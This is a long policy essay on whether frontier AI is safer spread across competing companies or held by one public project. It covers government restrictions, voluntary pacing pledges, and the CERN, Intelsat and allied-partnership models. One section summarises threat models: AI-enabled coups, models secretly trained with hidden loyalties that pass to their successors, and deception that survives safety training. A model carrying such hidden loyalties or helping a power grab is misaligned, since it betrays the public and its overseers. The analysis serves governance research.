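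No one has named a law that would have let the NSA enforce its request. But a request still puts some pressure on a company when it comes from an administration that has already blacklisted one developer and made it switch off two models. Keeping the details secret was reasonable, since publishing them early would have helped attackers. The public did get a warning on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national-security systems to change their encryption at once.

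VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, and approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. If the report is right, the United States government has had the power to stop dangerous models, which undercuts the idea that nobody outside the companies can. Outsiders still can't tell which models it stopped, why, or whether it would have decided differently for a company with better political connections.

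### Companies that choose their own users

Developers also restrict models without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. In September OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, after deciding that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

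Glasswing is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product when no law requires it. The choice of partners was sensible, since a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software can affect hundreds of millions of people. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom also invest in Anthropic, host its models or supply its chips. A hospital or a small country's water company may need protection just as much, but it had no right to apply, to hear reasons or to appeal. The same was true of Lutnick's list of trusted partners two months later, although a legislature can at least question public officials about how they chose.

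### When the regulator is also a customer

The defence department kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger to national security, and told the company that the two sides were "very close". It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while other contractors had to stop using it for the department's work. By August the government was discussing using Mythos in several sensitive areas. The company knows that officials who need its product this much will find it hard to carry out a threat to ban it.

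Depending on a company can also make a government harsher towards it. A department that wants better terms as a customer can use powers meant for security, as Hegseth did when he gave Anthropic a deadline to change its contract. A separate regulator that buys nothing from the developers would have less reason to go easy on them or to punish them, but it would be hard to staff. VandeHei reports that the NSA, which is part of the defence department, is the only federal agency with the people and skills to test the best models thoroughly.

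Courts are the main check on this kind of pressure, but they are slow. Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling, and the second court then disagreed on a closely related question. The June export order ended before a judge could have examined it. By some measures, that order was still a better stopping mechanism than anything the developers have set up for themselves, because it had a named official, a date and an immediate effect. The government could have kept those features and, within a few days, published the letter, the reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, leaving out the details of the flaw.

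## Is it safer for several companies to hold the capability, or for one public project?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models because the US government ordered it to restrict them. A government that owned the models could have switched them off itself, but it could also have kept a dangerous model running, with no separate company to refuse or complain. A public project would therefore need outside overseers as much as a private one does.

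### How a few people could use AI to take power

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the power stations running. Coups often fail because some of these helpers refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could do these helpers' work, so their refusal would no longer stop a coup.

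They describe three ways this could happen. First, a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only one person. Second, someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might pass that loyalty on when it helped build its successors. An army that bought one of those successors years later would not know whom the model really obeyed. Third, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who tried to stop them.

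Nothing published so far suggests that 2026 models could run an army or a ministry, but a company can already direct large numbers of agents without outsiders knowing. The public learned of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents only when the company announced their result.

The plotters' colleagues would also have to miss the plot or go along with it. An executive who wanted to misuse a company's agents today would probably need engineers to grant access and ignore the logs, and any of them could object. That protection weakens as agents take over more of the engineering. A hidden loyalty in a model would be even harder to detect. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which deceptive behaviour survived standard safety training in some models, so a model could pass its tests and still have a hidden loyalty.

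Rival developers with equally good models are the best reason to doubt that such a plot would succeed. They have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a competitor's product and a commercial reason to publicise it. They could also help the plotters' opponents defend themselves. This part of the argument favours having several developers rather than one, whether that one is public or private.

The danger can also arise without a plot. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research enough to put the first project far ahead of everyone else. That project could then become a world government in practice without having set out to. This is one of several possibilities in the note, and in another, competitors soon catch up.

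A speaker in a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox objects equally to “just a few giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs” and to one president controlling them, and wants those in the lead to let other companies and countries catch up. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, has a similar plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Under such a plan, adding developers would not necessarily speed up development.

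### Failures that spread and decisions nobody voted for

Concentration also exposes many users to one company's problems. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, users not covered by the order also lost access. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier.

A second supplier helps less if both have the same weakness. Mehta warns that a trick that works against one developer's agents may work against similar agents elsewhere before any developer has finished its own review. Bank regulators faced a comparable problem in 2008, when they checked banks one at a time and missed the risks that the banks shared. Mehta proposes stricter rules for any laboratory whose failure would harm the whole sector, and a score for how much damage a misaligned model could do:

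compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. Suppose two models have the same training compute and an autonomy of 0.8. One has a reach of 0.5, and the other, which only its developer uses, has a reach of 0.02. The first scores 25 times higher. Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models because a very capable model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score almost nothing. The Hugging Face break-in supports that choice, since the agents came mainly from a model with no customers.

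Mehta's scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because no US agency can yet require developers to submit such reports. The scheme shows that regulators could manage shared risks without merging the companies. A merger might increase those risks, because every user would then depend on one family of models with the same flaws.

A company's private decisions can also decide public matters. Sharma and Monalisa argue that governments increasingly use company-built systems to see, classify and predict, so these companies shape what a government can do without holding any office. Voters can remove a government and courts can strike down a law, but citizens have almost no influence over a developer's decisions. For example, if a company's model sorts benefit claims, a change to how it weighs evidence could affect thousands of people before any legislator hears of it.

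This objection applies more to private control than to concentration. Ten companies would make such decisions no more democratically than one, although a government could at least switch from one company to another. Public ownership would address more of the objection, provided the public could find out what the project was doing.

The leading companies may also be less separate than they look. Semafor reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was an early investor in Anthropic, and that his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. People with such ties may hesitate to expose one another, while a hostile competitor can bring information to light. Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the case put Ilya Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal on the public record.

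### What fewer projects would improve

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that pauses while its competitors continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. A single public project would have no domestic rival, so its managers could wait for a safety test to finish without worrying that a competitor would release first.

A single project might also protect its weights better. RAND, a research institute, ranks AI security in five levels. The third would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but no company had reached it in 2024, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The top levels are meant to keep out foreign governments, and companies may need help from their governments' intelligence agencies to reach them. Helping one organisation would be easier than helping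 five.

Having several projects could also increase the risk of disaster, since a single uncontrolled model might be enough to cause one. This differs from hosting, where having several hosts makes a developer safer because it needs only one of them to keep working. If each of five projects had an independent 3% chance of building an uncontrolled model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%. But the projects use similar methods, so their risks probably rise and fall together, which would bring the total closer to 3%. A single project's risk might also be lower than 3% without a race, or higher without competitors to point out its mistakes.

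### Whether the West should have one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western projects would concentrate power and would probably reduce racing between companies, but that it could either increase or reduce racing with China and either improve or weaken security.

The effect of a single American project on the race with China is hard to predict. If the United States pooled its compute and gained a longer lead, it could pause later, when the models became dangerous, without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do it more efficiently. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it awkward to pause when they were close to winning.

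It is also uncertain whether one project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

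A single public project would concentrate power more than several companies would. Customers would have less access to advanced AI, because a project without competitors has little reason to sell its best models. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can deal more closely with one project than with five. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or banning the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought objects that a powerful project could persuade a government to drop these policies. Competing companies don't need such a policy to make them sell their models, because they would fail otherwise.

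Some designs try to keep the benefits of both. One would let a single organisation do all the pretraining and ban it from doing anything else, while private companies adapted and sold the results. This would end the race to train larger models without giving one seller the whole market. However, much of the improvement in models now comes from later stages such as reinforcement learning, so the race could continue there. Someone would also have to make sure that the organisation never used its own models.

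Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would be harmful on balance because of the risks from concentrated power, though it says nobody should be confident either way. Events since 2024 have weakened its argument that governments could fairly easily control the race between Western companies, because Congress has yet to do so. They have strengthened its argument that competition would sometimes improve safety, because OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, though on narrower terms.

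The worry about governments now looks more serious. In its dispute with the defence department, Anthropic could refuse, go to court and tell the public. The staff of a government project would have found all three harder. That is a strong reason to keep at least some developers outside the state, even if the state should be able to stop any of them.

### What the companies did about their own speed

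Several companies are safer than one only if something restrains all of them, and events in 2026 tested whether anything would. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman agreed, Musk wrote “Dario is right”, and Hassabis supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

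Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the leaders as saying that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. Each company can in fact slow its own work, but not the work of the others. Companies that agree to hold back products may also break competition law. Later that autumn the White House removed some of that legal difficulty by having technology leaders sign an accord that allowed the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #188*. The accord was described as “morally binding”, which means there is no penalty for breaking it.

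Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work falls short. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. So many vulnerabilities suggest that the security work was overdue.

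Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody else saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The author nevertheless believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

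Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds were due to buy them that afternoon. Rosenbacke and colleagues had predicted that investors would not let frontier AI companies slow down. One day's share price can't refute that, especially as Anthropic kept selling its existing models, but it does suggest that a company can announce a short delay without frightening its shareholders.

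Amodei called a six-week pretraining pause “very substantial” for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, however, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

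The estimate assumes that Anthropic stops one pretraining run but continues the rest of its research. During the six weeks, its staff and agents can still test ideas, improve training methods and build on existing models, and the large run can use what they learn when it starts in January. The delay would matter more if the company had stopped that research too, or if progress depended mainly on having a new base model. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The figure is the middle of a range of simulated futures, so the real effect could be well above or below it.

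Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could eliminate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI even if it barely changed when dangerous AI arrived. The estimate also covers only time. If better security stopped someone from stealing the weights, the delay could do far more good than three extra days would.

Anthropic's second commitment could have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its results are not independent of Lifland's.

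| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A waiting period slows progress more than postponing a single run does, because it delays every round of improvement, and each delayed model starts helping with the next one later. Lifland calculated the figures for the longer wait on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even then, it wouldn't give the “extra year or two” that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

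OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other measures (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Companies could get round the limit by building a very capable model that predicts some unimportant text badly, such as text containing the letter Z. The limit would also not cover progress outside pretraining. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, which would make any agreed limit hard to enforce.

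Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. ChinaTalk argues that this fear is exaggerated for moderate slowdowns. If American companies held back new models for six months, the Chinese laboratories that follow them would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limiting American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites in 1987, when they trusted each other very little.

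On this evidence, competition allows some restraint, but voluntary restraint has been small compared with what the leaders say they need. Amodei accepts this and wants a law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced by Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be made safe, because Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. A legal limit on all developers would address the race without giving anyone a monopoly, so it is a serious alternative to a single public project.

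### Public and shared projects

Governments can also pay for, host or build frontier AI. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, and the Genesis Mission brings company models into the US Energy Department's national laboratories. The other public projects in the table are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who funds it? | Who hosts it? | Who builds the models? | Who oversees it? |
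|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | US government; companies donate computing and services | Public computing centres and company clouds | University researchers, mostly below the frontier | National Science Foundation and Congress |
| Genesis Mission | US government and company partners | National laboratories, with company hardware and clouds | Companies build general models; laboratories build scientific ones | Energy Department and Congress |
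| Body like CERN | Member governments | The body itself | Its staff and visiting scientists | A council of governments |
| Body like Intelsat | Governments and companies that buy stakes | The body or its contractors | The body and its contractors | Its owners, who vote according to their stakes |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Shared high-security sites | Companies and public staff together | The participating governments |
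| Open weights | The developer | Anyone with enough compute | A company, then anyone who changes the model | Courts and regulators, over each user separately |

Existing public budgets are tiny beside private ones. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, about $50 billion, comes to $137 million a day.

| Public programme | Budget | Equivalent in OpenAI's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | About 3 days for each year of the programme |
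| Genesis Mission, investments announced in December 2025 | More than $320 million | A little over 2 days |
| CERN | Roughly $1.5 billion a year | About 11 days |

NAIRR helps with the shortage of independent experts because researchers with public computing time can examine a published model without asking a company for money. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that contributed computing, software or access to models, so the researchers' independence still depends partly on corporate donations. The government, instead of companies, decides which questions deserve computing time, and it could pass over research that criticised its own use of AI. The full $2.6 billion would pay for a great deal of testing, but it would not be enough for universities to build a frontier model.

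The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, deals with a different dependence. OpenAI had already put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons. When a model runs on a publicly owned machine, the company can't easily switch it off or read what scientists type into it. But the laboratory gets a finished model and may know little about how the company trained it. Officials also become responsible for how people use the model, and most of that use will be secret in a weapons laboratory.

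CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an attractive model for people who want frontier AI to be open science. Its founding treaty rules out military work, requires it to publish its results, and gives each member state one vote on its council. An AI laboratory under those rules would end much of the secrecy around training, and no single company or country could direct it alone. However, the duty to publish would be dangerous if the results included model weights that could help people make weapons. Without that duty, the project would lose much of CERN's appeal, and the public would have to rely on a council of governments to disclose what it had built.

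Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation that ran communications satellites as a business. Members voted according to their stakes, and the United States started with about 61%. Other countries accepted this because they got a useful service and could own a share of it. Researchers at Forethought have discussed a US-led version for AI that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. The paper's author tentatively thinks such a project would be feasible and desirable, though Forethought presents the work as unfinished.

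An AI project modelled on Intelsat would give allied countries a vote on decisions that American companies now make without them. It would do less to restrain the United States, which could outvote all the other members while it held a majority. Requiring a supermajority to approve dangerous training runs would help, but American leaders might then refuse to join. The project would also earn money from its models, so the governments overseeing it would have the same commercial motive that critics now worry about in the companies.

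Belfield's proposed allied partnership is closest to a single Western project. The United States, its allies and companies would start with a pilot, invest more if it worked, bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Governments would reward members with advanced chips, a strong incentive because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each kind of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield argues that a partnership would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single countries.

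The partnership would put racing companies under one authority that could stop a training run, and several governments would have to agree to misuse it. Once it had absorbed its rivals, though, no outside developer would have comparable models to check it with. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more compute, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms mattered more. Kaplan says algorithms have dominated recent progress, which is a problem for the plan because a group that found a method that needed much less compute might not need the partnership's chips.

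Open weights offer a check that requires neither a monopoly nor a treaty. Once a developer publishes a model, outsiders can study it without permission, customers can keep using it if the company fails, and nobody can secretly change the copies they hold. Researchers can look for hidden loyalties, although current methods may miss them. Publication also stops a small group from keeping that model to itself. But the developer can no longer cut off a criminal or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous, so the state has to police everyone who uses the model.

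The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. In ordinary times, that may be close enough to limit a dominant company. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a few months could become a decisive lead, and the most important models would be ones their developers had not released.
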